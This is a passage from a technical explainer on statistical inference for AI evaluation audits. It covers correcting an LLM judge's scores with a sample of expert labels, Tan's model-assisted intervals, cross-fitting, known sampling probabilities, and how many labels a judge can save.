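$$\ell_{\mathrm{CAL}}(\gamma) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Bigl[R_i e^{-\gamma^{\top} f(X_i)} + (1-R_i)\,\gamma^{\top} f(X_i)\Bigr].$$

Minimising it with a Lasso penalty gives fitted probabilities that satisfy

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{R_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)} = 1, \qquad \Bigl|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{R_i f_j(X_i)}{\hat\pi(X_i)} - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f_j(X_i)\Bigr| \le \lambda \quad\text{for every covariate } j.$$

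The first condition makes the weights of the labelled cases add up to $N$. The second makes the weighted labelled cases resemble the full set. If 30% of all cases are medical questions and $\lambda$ is 0.02, medical questions must make up between 28% and 32% of the weighted labelled cases. The tolerance is necessary because exact balance on every covariate is unworkable when covariates outnumber cases. Ning and colleagues note that the balance equations then have no unique solution.

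The outcome model comes next, and its loss uses the probabilities just fitted:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{WL}}(\alpha;\hat\gamma) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N R_i\,\frac{1-\hat\pi(X_i)}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\{Y_i-\alpha^{\top} f(X_i)\}^2.$$

This loss is least squares with unequal weights. A labelled case that had a 50% chance of being labelled gets a weight of 1, and one that had a 10% chance gets a weight of 9. The second case can be thought of as representing ten cases, itself and nine without labels. The loss therefore fits the model to the unlabelled cases, where its predictions replace the missing labels.

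The weighted residuals also average exactly zero, which reduces the estimator to a simpler form:

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\bigl[R_iY_i + (1-R_i)\,\hat m(X_i)\bigr].$$

The estimate uses the label where there is one and the prediction where there isn't, so it cannot fall outside the range of the labels and predictions. If these all lie between 0 and 1, the estimated pass rate does too, which the general formula does not guarantee.

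$B$ is at most the largest entry of $b$ times the sum of the absolute errors in $\hat\alpha$. Both factors are now of order $\sqrt{\log p/N}$, so $B$ is of order $\log p/N$, and the same argument works for $C$. Only $A$ matters in a large sample. The analyst computes each case's contribution to the estimate, takes the variance $\hat V$ of those contributions and reports $\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat V/N}$, without adjusting for having fitted the two models.

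If both models are wrong and the outcome model is linear, $B$ and $C$ are still negligible. The interval then has its stated coverage for the expected value of $A$, which generally differs from $\theta$. An evaluator would not be able to detect the difference from the output.

### The guarantees and their conditions

Tan states three properties that a method might have.

- **G1.** The estimate is consistent if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct.
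- **G2.** The interval is valid if the propensity model is correct, even if the outcome model is wrong.
- **G3.** The interval is valid if the outcome model is correct, even if the propensity model is wrong.

He calls an interval model-assisted if it has G2 or G3, and doubly robust if it has both. An audit that uses a fallible judge needs G2.

All three also require unconfoundedness and overlap. For overlap, Tan's proofs require the limiting probability $\bar\pi$ to stay above a fixed positive number, not merely above zero. Without this lower bound, one labelled case could represent thousands of others and dominate the estimate. Estimating a single mean doesn't require an upper bound below one, so some cases can be labelled with certainty.

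The sparsity condition is harder to judge. Let $s_\gamma$ and $s_\alpha$ be the numbers of nonzero coefficients in $\bar\pi$ and $\bar m$. The interval is valid if

$$\frac{(s_\gamma + s_\alpha)\log p}{\sqrt N} \to 0.$$

Consistency alone needs much less. With a linear outcome model, it is enough that $(s_\gamma+s_\alpha)\log p/N$ goes to zero.

The result holds in the limit, but the size of the ratio gives an evaluator some idea of whether a particular sample is large enough. Tan applied the method to 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom received a procedure called right heart catheterisation. He started from 75 covariates and added interactions between pairs of them, for a total of 1,855 terms. The square root of 5,735 is 76 and the logarithm of 1,855 is 7.5, so the ratio reaches 1 when the two models together use about ten terms. Models built from 75 covariates chosen by specialists,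 plus their interactions, may well need more than ten.

Sparsity is also a strong requirement for a wrong model, according to Smucler, Rotnitzky and Robins (2019) in *A unifying approach for doubly-robust $\ell_1$ regularized estimation of causal contrasts*. Even if the true outcome depends on only four covariates, a model of the wrong form may use dozens of others to compensate, and its limit is then not sparse. They knew of no general conditions that rule this out and called the question open. In one favourable case, the outcome is a curved, increasing function of a sparse linear score, and a linear model fitted to it picks out the right covariates under further assumptions. But even there, they could verify the rest of their conditions only in a "somewhat artificial setting". The guarantee of validity under a wrong outcome model therefore covers only models that are wrong in a fairly simple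 way. An expert's verdict on a long answer might depend slightly on hundreds of features of the text, in which case these theorems would not apply to a Lasso model of the verdict.

### Linear and logistic outcome models

With a linear outcome model, Tan's interval has both G2 and G3. But many evaluations have pass-or-fail labels, for which the natural outcome model is logistic regression. When the same procedure uses a weighted logistic loss instead of weighted least squares, its interval has G2 but not G3.

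The difference arises in $B$. Changing a coefficient slightly in a linear model changes each prediction in proportion to the covariate alone, but in a logistic model the change also depends on the slope of the curve. This slope is $\bar m(1-\bar m)$, which is 0.25 for a case with a 50% predicted chance of passing and 0.09 for one with a 90% chance. To keep $B$ small, the weighted labelled cases must therefore match the full set in each covariate multiplied by this slope. If the propensity model is correct, they match apart from noise, because correct weights balance every function of the covariates. If it is wrong, the calibration loss balances only the covariates themselves, and an error of order $\sqrt{\log p/N}$ can remain.

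Tan sketches an alternative that builds the slopes into the calibration loss instead, which gives G3 but loses G2. Getting both properties is awkward because each loss then depends on the other model's coefficients. Smucler and colleagues do it by dividing the cases into three parts. They fit preliminary models on one part, use them to set the weights for new fits on another, compute the estimate on the third, and then rotate the roles. Their interval has both properties even with a logistic outcome model, so the asymmetry is specific to Tan's simpler procedure.

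Losing G3 matters little for an audit. G3 helps only when the outcome model is exactly right and the probabilities are wrong, whereas in an audit the probabilities are normally right and the outcome model is not. It also wouldn't make sense to choose a linear model for pass/fail labels just to keep G3. Such a model can predict chances below 0% or above 100%, so it is rarely correct, as G3 requires.

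### Coverage in simulations

Tan tested the method on an enlarged version of Kang and Schafer's artificial population, in which an analyst sees distorted versions of the variables that matter. Four covariates affected the outcome and the chance of observing it, and up to 196 others were noise. Both fitted models used the distorted variables. To make one of them wrong, Tan generated either the outcomes or the treatment from the undistorted variables. In the first of two configurations, the same covariate had the strongest influence on both the outcome and the chance of observing it, and in the second, its effect on the outcome was weaker.

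The table gives the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true value in 1,000 repetitions with $N = 800$ and $p = 200$. In each cell, the standard Lasso comes first and Tan's method second.

| Outcome model | Both models right | Only the propensity model right | Only the outcome model right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, configuration 1 | 85.9 / 89.1 | 91.0 / 91.5 | 92.5 / 91.2 |
| Linear, configuration 2 | 85.8 / 88.5 | 86.6 / 91.8 | 92.6 / 90.1 |
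| Logistic, configuration 1 | 87.6 / 92.0 | 91.6 / 92.8 | 91.4 / 91.2 |
| Logistic, configuration 2 | 90.9 / 93.6 | 92.5 / 93.3 | 93.1 / 92.7 |

The middle column is the relevant one for an audit. With a linear outcome model, Tan's intervals covered the truth 91.5% of the time in the first configuration and 91.8% in the second, against 91.0% and 86.6% for the standard fits. The large gain in the second configuration comes mostly from lower bias. The standard estimate was too low by 0.040 on average, more than half its standard deviation, while Tan's was too low by 0.019. In the first configuration, the two methods had almost the same bias and coverage. Each coverage figure in the table has a standard error of roughly one percentage point, so a difference of half a point means little.

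The other columns are less favorable to Tan's method. When only the outcome model was right, the standard Lasso did slightly better in all four rows, although no theorem guarantees its coverage there. For linear models, Tan's coverage was lowest when both models were right, so a wrong model cannot be the main reason for the shortfall. In the first configuration with both models right, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.083, while the typical estimated standard error was 0.071. (The 2018 version swaps the labels on these two figures, but its coverage figures fit only this reading.) Intervals about 15% too narrow, combined with a small bias, are enough to explain coverage of 89%.

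None of this contradicts the theorems, which are asymptotic. They guarantee that coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows under the stated conditions, but they don't establish how large the sample must be. Here 800 cases are probably too few, because the sparsity ratio should be close to zero, and with four relevant covariates in each model it is $8 \times 5.3/28 = 1.5$.

In Tan's results, doubling the number of cases from 400 to 800 did not consistently bring coverage closer to 95%. When only the propensity model was right, coverage for linear models rose with 200 covariates, from 90.3% to 91.5% in one configuration and from 91.3% to 91.8% in the other, but fell with 100 covariates, from 91.6% to 90.9% and from 92.6% to 91.2%. An interval with 91.5% coverage misses the true value in 8.5% of samples instead of 5%, so an evaluator who quoted the theorem and reported a 95% interval at this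 sample size would overstate the evidence. A simulation with the evaluation's own numbers of cases and covariates would be a better guide.

The simulation is also favourable in that its noise covariates are independent of all the relevant variables, so even the wrong model's limit involves only the four relevant covariates. The design therefore guarantees the sparse limit that Smucler and colleagues worry about.

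On the intensive-care data, Tan's method and the standard fits gave similar estimates of the procedure's effect on 30-day survival, at −5.3 and −5.5 percentage points respectively, both with a margin of 2.5 points. As Tan acknowledges, it is hard to tell from real data which interval is more trustworthy, because nobody knows the true effect.

### Related methods

The standard fits in these comparisons follow Belloni and colleagues (*Econometrica*, 2017) and Farrell (2015). According to Tan, their intervals are valid when both models are correct, under a sparsity condition like his. His method is therefore more robust without requiring the true model to be sparser, although it does require the wrong model's limit to be sparse.

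Ning and colleagues showed that one particular weighting of the propensity loss restores a valid interval when the propensity model is wrong, and that one particular weighting of the outcome loss does so when the outcome model is wrong. For a logistic propensity model and a linear outcome model, these are the same two losses as Tan's, though derived differently. Their method also adjusts the propensity model until the covariates selected by the outcome model balance exactly, then estimates the mean by simple weighting. They reason that imbalance matters only in covariates that predict the outcome.

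The idea of matching each loss to the other model predates both papers. Smucler and colleagues trace it to Vermeulen and Vansteelandt's 2015 work on models with few covariates. They credit Avagyan and Vansteelandt, in 2017, with first noticing its value for the Lasso, though that version repeats its fitting steps in a loop, and nobody had proved that the loop would converge.

*High-dimensional Model-assisted Inference for Local Average Treatment Effects with Instrumental Variables* (Sun and Tan, 2020) extends the approach to a more complicated design, in which people partly choose their own treatment. It uses an instrument, which is something that affects the outcome only by changing who gets the treatment. The estimate needs models of the instrument, the treatment and the outcome. Earlier high-dimensional intervals were valid only if all three models were correct, but this one requires only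 the instrument model to be correct. As in an audit, the interval's validity depends on the most nearly random part of the process.

### Wrong models and slow models

Authors in this field use "doubly robust" for two different properties, which Smucler and colleagues separate. Both are easiest to see in a formula for bias. If the analyst fits the two models on separate data, the bias of the estimate given those fits is

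$$E\Bigl[\{\hat m(X)-m(X)\}\Bigl\{1-\frac{\pi(X)}{\hat\pi(X)}\Bigr\}\Bigr],$$

where $m$ and $\pi$ are the true functions. It is the average of a product of two errors, one from each model.

Rate double robustness allows the models to be learned slowly, provided that both fits converge to the truth and the product of their errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$. An error of order $N^{-0.15}$ in one model is acceptable if the other's is of order $N^{-0.4}$, because the product is of order $N^{-0.55}$. In terms of sparsity, one model can be complicated if the other is simple. With a million cases, and ignoring logarithms, Tan's condition requires both models to use far fewer than 1,000 covariates, whereas the rate condition would allow one to use 10,000 if the other used ten. Cross-fitting makes this tradeoff possible without further limits on how complicated the models may be.

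Model double robustness covers the case where one of the two models is wrong. The wrong model's fit converges to something other than the truth, so its error never shrinks. The bias is then only as small as the error in the correct model, which for a Lasso can be of order $\sqrt{\log p/N}$. As before, this is why the special loss functions are needed. Smucler and colleagues say that earlier Lasso methods had one kind of double robustness or the other, and they prove that theirs has both. Their method also partly relaxes Tan's sparsity condition. The correct model must still be very sparse, but the wrong model's limit can be somewhat less sparse.

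An evaluator needs to know which property a method has, because rate robustness does not help when a judge is used as is. A judge with a fixed prompt gets no closer to the experts' average verdict as the evaluator collects more cases. Recalibrating its scores with a simple regression can reduce the error, but only to that of the best fit the regression allows. A more flexible model, trained on the labels with cross-fitting, might converge to the truth, but a few hundred labels will seldom be enough to get it close.

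G2 remains, and it depends on the probabilities. If the analyst has to estimate them, the second bracket in the bias formula goes to zero only gradually, and most of Tan's proof is devoted to controlling what is left of it. The bracket is zero from the start if the evaluator has set the probabilities.

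## What known sampling probabilities make unnecessary

An audit does not require fitting a propensity model, because the evaluator sets every $\pi_i$. Both $\hat\pi$ and $\bar\pi$ therefore equal the true probability. In the decomposition $\hat\theta = A + B + C$, every part of $C$ contains the factor $1/\hat\pi(X_i) - 1/\bar\pi(X_i)$, which is now zero, so $C$ is zero. Tan's weighted loss for the outcome model was designed to keep $C$ small, so an audit does not need it.

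The other error term becomes

$$B = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\{\hat m(X_i) - \bar m(X_i)\}\Bigl(1 - \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\Bigr).$$

If the outcome model is a judge with a fixed prompt, there is no fitting error, so $B$ is zero too. Only $A$ is left, and its expected value is $\theta$ no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

### Why cross-fitting is enough

$B$ matters when the evaluator uses the audit labels to recalibrate the judge. Cross-fitting splits the cases into folds, for example five, and predicts each fold with a model fitted on the other four, so a case's prediction doesn't depend on which cases in its own fold received labels. Given the other folds, the first bracket is constant and the second averages zero, so $B$ has mean zero at any sample size. This requires drawing the audit cases independently across folds. An evaluator who wants an exact number of labels can draw a fixed number within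 each fold.

Given the fitted models, the part of $B$ that comes from one fold has variance

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i \in \text{fold}}\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\{\hat m(X_i)-\bar m(X_i)\}^2.$$

If every $\pi_i$ is at least some fixed positive number, $B$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$ times the typical gap between the fitted model and its limit. The interval's width is also of order $1/\sqrt N$, so $B$ becomes negligible relative to the width as long as the gap goes to zero, however slowly. In the limit, even a gap of order $N^{-0.05}$ is small enough, although it shrinks by only 37% when the data grow ten-thousandfold.

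*Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (Aronow, Robins and colleagues, 2021) gives this result for randomized trials. Its cross-fitted estimator is exactly unbiased in finite samples, and the error is of order $1/\sqrt N$ if the fitted coefficients converge to any limit, even a wrong one. Some such condition is necessary because the folds share data. If the fits are unstable, a chance imbalance in each fold can change the predictions for the others, which correlates the folds' errors, and the usual variance formula omits this correlation.

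The argument does not depend on the number of nonzero coefficients, so it does not require sparsity. The Lasso's shrinkage, which was a problem when the probabilities were unknown, now only makes the residuals larger and the interval wider. A random forest or a fine-tuned language model could replace the Lasso.

The choice of loss function still affects precision. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of $\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-m(X_i))^2$ over all cases. To estimate that sum from the labelled cases, the analyst divides by $\pi_i$ again, which gives each labelled case a weight of $(1-\pi_i)/\pi_i^2$. Aronow and colleagues recommend these weights, which make the estimate at least as precise in large samples as inverse weighting without a model. They give a case with a 10% chance of a label 45 times the weight of one with a 50% chance, compared with nine times under Tan's weights.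 If every case has the same chance, both methods reduce to ordinary least squares.

### Why a method has to use the probabilities

Knowing the sampling probabilities helps only if the estimate uses them. *Toward a Curse of Dimensionality Appropriate (CODA) Asymptotic Theory for Semi-parametric Models* (Robins and Ritov, 1997) proves this. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (Robins and Wasserman, 2012) gives a later version of the example, with 1,000 cases that have 100,000 covariates each. No two cases are alike, so you can't infer one case's label from another's with certainty. Long AI answers are similar in this respect.

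*The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) gives a short proof, illustrated here with round numbers. An evaluator has 1,600 answers. Half have a 75% chance of being labeled and half have a 25% chance, and the two kinds alternate so finely across the covariates that nobody could tell them apart without the recorded probabilities. In the first scenario, experts would pass 62.5% of both kinds. In the second, they would pass 75% of the first kind and 25% of the second. The table shows the expected results.

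| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True pass rate | 62.5% | 50% |
| Passes among 600 labelled answers with a 75% chance | 375 | 450 |
| Passes among 200 labelled answers with a 25% chance | 125 | 50 |
| Pass rate among all 800 labelled answers | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Inverse-weighted estimate | 62.5% | 50% |

Without the probabilities, the analyst sees 800 labels and 500 passes in both scenarios and cannot tell them apart. Knowing the probabilities lets the analyst correctly calculate $450/0.75 + 50/0.25 = 800$ passes out of 1,600 in the second scenario.

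Enough data would reveal any particular pattern of this kind, but for every sample size there is a finer pattern that the data cannot reveal. The method is therefore not uniformly consistent, meaning that no sample size guarantees a good estimate for all outcome functions. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins (2015)*, no estimator is uniformly consistent without further assumptions if the sampling probabilities are unknown, and even if they are known, an estimator that ignores them is not uniformly consistent.

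Inverse weighting succeeds, and it even comes with an interval that is valid at every sample size. If every probability is at least $\delta$, the interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2N\delta^2}},$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% coverage. The price is width. For the earlier audit of 10,000 outputs with a 4% chance of a label, the margin is 34 points, ten times that of the corrected score.

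Aronow and colleagues tested the theory in three artificial trials with a true effect of zero. In the hardest trial, the chances of treatment and of a good outcome both jumped between 10% and 90% across very narrow bins. Methods that used the true treatment probabilities had much smaller errors at all sample sizes. Doubly robust estimates that learned both models with random forests did badly even in the two smoother trials.

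### The modellers' reply

The example began as a challenge to Bayesian statistics. The known probabilities enter the likelihood only as constants, so they drop out of a Bayesian analysis unless the prior links them to the outcomes. According to Robins and Wasserman, the economist Christopher Sims replied that the analysis fails because it assumes no smoothness. If similar cases have similar outcomes, each label gives information about similar cases. Robins and Wasserman answer that with so many covariates, only extreme smoothness would help, and assuming it would introduce a large bias.

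*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) gives a better reply, which is that the prior is at fault. For missing outcomes, the selection bias is the covariance between a case's expected outcome and its chance of being observed, divided by the average chance. In the second scenario above, this is $0.0625/0.5$, or 12.5 points. An analyst who gives the two functions independent priors may believe that this assumes nothing about the selection bias. But two independent random functions of many variables are nearly uncorrelated, so the prior implies that the bias is close to zero. In one of Linero's models, the prior variance of the bias is inversely proportional to the number of covariates. Recording more facts about each case therefore makes the analyst more certain that there is no selection bias, which is absurd. Linero's remedy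 is to include the propensity score in the outcome model. In the table, this would mean estimating a separate pass rate for each kind of answer, which gives the right result in both scenarios.

*On that example of Robins and Ritov (2022)* defends Bayesian methods differently. It argues that a posterior describes the model's parameters, and that estimating a population average from it requires outside information about how the sample arose. Combining the posterior with the known sampling mechanism gives almost exactly the inverse-weighted estimate. Robins and Wasserman dismiss such constructions as "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone would bother with them.

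Plain inverse weighting is unbiased, but it can be so imprecise that it is useless. In Basu's example, a circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. A statistician gives Sambo, an elephant of average size, a 99% chance of selection, and the other 49 share the remaining 1% equally. If Sambo is selected, the estimated total is barely more than his own weight. If Jumbo, the largest, is selected, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

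Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, show the same weakness in less extreme conditions. They used samples of 100 with observation probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the outcomes ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 and were unrelated to those probabilities, a Bayesian estimator that ignored the probabilities had about an eighth of the mean squared error of plain inverse weighting. When the outcomes and probabilities were correlated, the same estimator was biased upwards, by about five points according to their formula, and more data would not reduce the bias. An estimator that grouped cases with similar probabilities did best in the correlated case.

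For an audit, the stronger case is for using the known sampling probabilities. Both sides' best methods use them, and the modellers' criticism applies mainly to weighting without a model, which an audit avoids by using the judge as the model.

### The precedent in randomized trials

Medical researchers have argued for years over the same combination in randomized trials, where treatment probabilities are known and analysts often use regression to adjust for patients' initial characteristics, such as age or severity of illness. David Freedman objected in *On Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data* (2008) that randomization does not justify the regression's assumptions. He treated the patients and their potential outcomes as fixed, so only the treatment assignment was random. Under those conditions, adjustment introduced a small bias and could make the estimate less precise, and the usual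 standard errors could be wrong.

Winston Lin answered him in *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data* (2013). The loss of precision arises when the regression forces both arms of the trial to share one slope. If each arm has its own slope, adjustment cannot reduce precision in large samples, even if the true relationship is not linear. Robust "sandwich" standard errors are then either right or too large, and the bias shrinks faster than the width of the interval. Lin's method applies directly to an audit. With the labelled cases as one arm and the judge's score as the only covariate, it gives the tuned correction, whose slope was 0.68 in the earlier example.

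Wager, Du, Taylor and Tibshirani extended the argument to many covariates in *High-Dimensional Regression Adjustments in Randomized Experiments* (2016). They proposed a form of cross-fitting that keeps the estimate unbiased in finite samples and works with the Lasso, random forests or neural networks.

The US Food and Drug Administration accepted much of this in its May 2023 guidance, *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products*. The guidance allows adjustment with a linear model even if the model is misspecified, and recommends robust standard errors in many such cases. The agency is more cautious about large numbers of covariates, and advises companies to discuss these plans with it first. It also expects companies to specify the adjustment before anyone sees which treatment produced which results. The equivalent for an evaluator is to choose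 the judge, prompt and recalibration method before seeing the reference labels.

### Tuning the judge on the audit labels

An evaluator who skips both this step and cross-fitting can lose the guarantee even when the sampling probabilities are known exactly. In the extreme case, a recalibration memorises all 400 labels. Every residual is then zero, so the correction and the reported margin of error are also zero, however bad the predictions are for the other 9,600 outputs.

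The damage depends on how many coefficients the evaluator fits. Suppose an ordinary regression has 200 coefficients and 400 labels from a very large set of outputs. Even if the linear model is correct and the covariates are normally distributed, the average squared residual is half the true noise variance, and the variance of the estimate is about double what the noise alone would produce. The reported standard error is therefore half what it should be, so a 95% interval contains the truth about 67% of the time. With two coefficients, the standard error is less than 1% too small, which is why tuning a single $\lambda$ on the audit labels does little harm.

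Song and colleagues used housing data to measure the effect of training a predictor on the same labels used for inference, with 90% intervals for four regression coefficients. When they trained the predictor on 1,000 separate labels plus the 1,000 used for inference, coverage fell to between 47% and 54% for three coefficients and was 88% for the fourth. With 23,000 separate labels, reusing the same 1,000 did not visibly reduce coverage. Training only on separate labels kept coverage between 88% and 97%.

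Cross-fitting has to include every step that uses the labels. Song and colleagues list preprocessing, variable selection and the choice of settings. For a judge, the list should also include the examples of graded answers in its prompt. An automated prompt search can be rerun within each set of training folds, but a person who has read all 400 labels cannot rewrite the prompt independently of them. In that case it is simpler to develop the prompt on one set of labels and draw a new sample for the audit.

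Cross-fitting protects coverage but does not guarantee narrower intervals. Song and colleagues found that cross-fitted intervals were sometimes wider than those from the labels alone when there were 1,000 labels and only three weak predictors.

### When the labelled share is tiny

Trials usually give each treatment to a substantial share of patients, but an audit may label very few of its outputs. A budget of 400 labels covers 4% of 10,000 outputs and 0.04% of a million. At that budget, the smallest sampling probability approaches zero as the number of outputs grows, so theorems that assume a fixed positive lower bound no longer apply.

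The width of the interval that was valid at every sample size depends on $N\delta^2$, which for equal probabilities is $n^2/N$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $N$ is the number of outputs. With 400 labels, going from 10,000 outputs to a million raises this interval's margin from 34 points to 340. The ordinary margin for the corrected score rises only from 3.35 points to 3.42, because it depends mainly on $n$.

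*Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean* (Zhang, Chakrabortty and Bradic, 2021) develops a theory that allows the chance of a label to shrink towards zero. Precision then depends on an effective sample size of $N$ divided by the average of $1/\pi_i$. This equals the expected number of labels if all the probabilities are equal, but it can be far smaller if they differ. Suppose half of 10,000 outputs have a 7.9% chance of a label and the other half 0.1%. The evaluator can expect 400 labels, but only five from the second half, and the effective sample size is about 20.

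Their intervals require both models to be correct because they estimate the sampling probabilities. When the evaluator knows these probabilities, $C$ is still zero and cross-fitting still gives $B$ a mean of zero. But the fitted model must still converge as the number of *labels* grows. The normal approximation behind the interval also depends on the number of labels, so 400 labels is still not a large sample even with a million judged outputs.

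### Estimating a probability that is already known

Replacing a known probability with an estimate can improve precision. Suppose the evaluator ignores the judge and labels each of the 10,000 outputs independently with 4% probability. Weighting every label by 25 gives a margin of 8.6 points. Replacing the 4% with the share of outputs actually labelled is the same as taking the plain average of the labels, which has a margin of 3.8 points. Using the share labelled within each topic would also correct for a sample that happened to include too many medical questions.

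Aronow and colleagues note that such gains require, among other conditions, a propensity model that is certain to contain the true probabilities. *When Is the Estimated Propensity Score Better?*, a 2023 analysis of inverse weighting with a logistic model, found that the estimated score outperforms the true one only if the number of cases is large relative to the square of the number of covariates. An evaluator who estimates the probabilities from hundreds of text features would bring back the error term $C$ for little benefit, since a useful outcome model already removes most of the same noise.

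## How much precision a judge adds

With 400 labels from 10,000 outputs, using the judge narrows the margin of error for the wider population from 3.8 points to 3.3. Another measure of the judge's contribution is the number of extra labels that would narrow the margin by the same amount. That number depends mostly on the squared correlation between the outcome model's predictions and the reference labels.

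### From correlation to labels saved

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the reference labels and $\rho$ their correlation with the predictions. A least-squares prediction splits $\sigma^2$ into a part it explains, $\rho^2\sigma^2$, and a part left in the residuals, $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$. All $N$ cases have a prediction, but only the $n$ labelled ones have a residual. If every case has the same chance of a label, the variance of the tuned correction, for a claim about the wider population, is therefore approximately

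$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\rho^2\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2}{n}.$$

An estimate from the labels alone has variance $\sigma^2/n$. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the first term is negligible, so using the judge reduces the variance by a share $\rho^2$. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the same precision then requires that share fewer labels. The saving is 9% at a correlation of 0.3, 25% at 0.5 and 81% at 0.9.

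In the example, the correlation is 0.52 and its square is 0.27. The 400 labels and the judge together give the same precision as 539 labels alone. If the judge scores all 10,000 outputs, an evaluator needs only 296 labels to match the precision of 400 labels alone. The plain correction saves less, about 21% instead of 27%, because the judge's raw verdicts are not the least-squares prediction.

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how many expert labels it saves. A judge that is right about 92% of good answers and 92% of bad ones saves 71% of the labels if the system's true pass rate is 50%, 46% if it is 90%, and only 16% if it is 98%. At a 98% pass rate, more than four in five of the answers that the judge fails are actually good, so a fail is weak evidence of what an expert would decide.

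### Planning the number of labels

Kim turns the variance formula into a rule for planning an evaluation. Let $n^*$ be the number of labels that the evaluator would need without a judge, and $R^2$ an estimate of $\rho^2$ from earlier data. Setting the variance above equal to $\sigma^2/n^*$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-R^2)}{1 - R^2\,n^*/N}.$$

As the number of judged outputs grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the required $n$ falls toward its lower limit of $n^*(1-R^2)$.

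In Kim's example, the target is the precision of 200 human labels, and $R^2$ is 0.7. With 2,000 judged outputs, the formula gives $60/0.93$, or about 65 human labels. The table shows how many labels are needed for the same target at other values of $R^2$, including 0.27 from the running example.

| Judged outputs | $R^2 = 0.1$ | $R^2 = 0.27$ | $R^2 = 0.7$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 189 | 169 | 92 |
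| 800 | 185 | 157 | 73 |
| 2,000 | 182 | 150 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 180 | 147 | 61 |
| No limit | 180 | 146 | 60 |

Judging more outputs brings quickly diminishing returns. With an $R^2$ of 0.7, going from 400 judged outputs to 2,000 saves 27 labels, and going from 2,000 to 10,000 saves four more. This matters if the judge is expensive to run. To match 400 labels in the running example, judging 10,000 outputs saves 104 labels, so the judge saves money only if a label costs more than about 96 times as much as a judgment. Judging 2,000 outputs still saves 91 labels, and the break-even ratio falls to 22.

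The main danger is overestimating $R^2$. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot study, or an overfitted model, can cause this and leave the evaluation with too few labels. If the true value in the example is 0.4 instead of 0.7, the 65 labels are worth only 106 rather than 200. For roughly normal scores, an $R^2$ of 0.7 from a pilot of 40 pairs is compatible with true values from about 0.5, which would require 105 labels, to about 0.83, which would require 37. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low $R^2$, or checking how the required number of labels changes over a plausible range of values. If the guess is wrong, the interval remains valid because the evaluator computes it from the observed residuals, but a guess that is too high makes it wider than planned.

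Kim also argues that a judge doesn't need high agreement with people to be useful, since even a modest $R^2$ reduces the number of labels needed. This is true, but at an $R^2$ of 0.1 the reduction is at most 20 labels in 200.

### Judges no better than the system they grade

Evaluators most want help with the newest systems, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can at best halve the number of labels needed, whatever method the evaluator uses to correct the judge's bias.

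For pass/fail verdicts, this limit follows from a short argument if the evaluator labels a random sample and answers the judge passes are more likely to be good than answers it fails. The judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the reference label, and the system's accuracy is its true pass rate $\theta$. A judge that passed every answer would have accuracy $\theta$, so the theorem applies to judges that are no more accurate than that.

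The system's errors are its bad answers, whether the judge passes or fails them. The judge's errors are the bad answers it passes and the good answers it fails. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the system, it must fail at least as many good answers as bad ones, so at most half of its fails are correct.

For two yes/no variables, the squared correlation is the product of two differences:

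$$\rho^2 = \bigl[P(Y{=}0 \mid S{=}0) - P(Y{=}0 \mid S{=}1)\bigr]\,\bigl[P(S{=}0 \mid Y{=}0) - P(S{=}0 \mid Y{=}1)\bigr].$$

The first bracket cannot exceed the share of fails that are correct, which is at most one half, and the second cannot exceed 1. So $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and the tuned correction saves at most half the labels. Chen and colleagues show that for yes/no verdicts, no estimator in a broad class has a smaller large-sample variance than the tuned correction.

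The exact ceiling is lower still, at $1 - 1/(2\theta)$, which is 17% for a system with a 60% pass rate and 44% for one with a 90% pass rate. It approaches 50% only as the pass rate approaches 100%. Replacing pass/fail verdicts with graded scores doesn't raise the ceiling if no cut-off on the recalibrated score would beat passing everything.

The assumption about the direction of the verdicts is necessary. The reversed judge from earlier agreed with people on only 13% of outputs, far below the system's 81%, yet a perfectly reversed judge would save every label once the evaluator noticed the reversal. Grading can also be easier than answering, which offers a more practical way around the limit. The limit applies to the accuracy of the verdicts rather than the judge's general ability, and a judge that has a reference solution or can run the code it is grading may be more accurate than a system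 that is better at the task itself.

A judge that is more accurate than the system doesn't guarantee a large saving either. The judge in the running example agrees with people on 87% of outputs and the system is right on 81%, so the theorem does not apply, but the saving is only 27%. The two brackets are 0.68 and 0.40, and the second is low because the judge catches fewer than half of the bad answers. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings even smaller than the theoretical limit.

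### Savings measured in 2026

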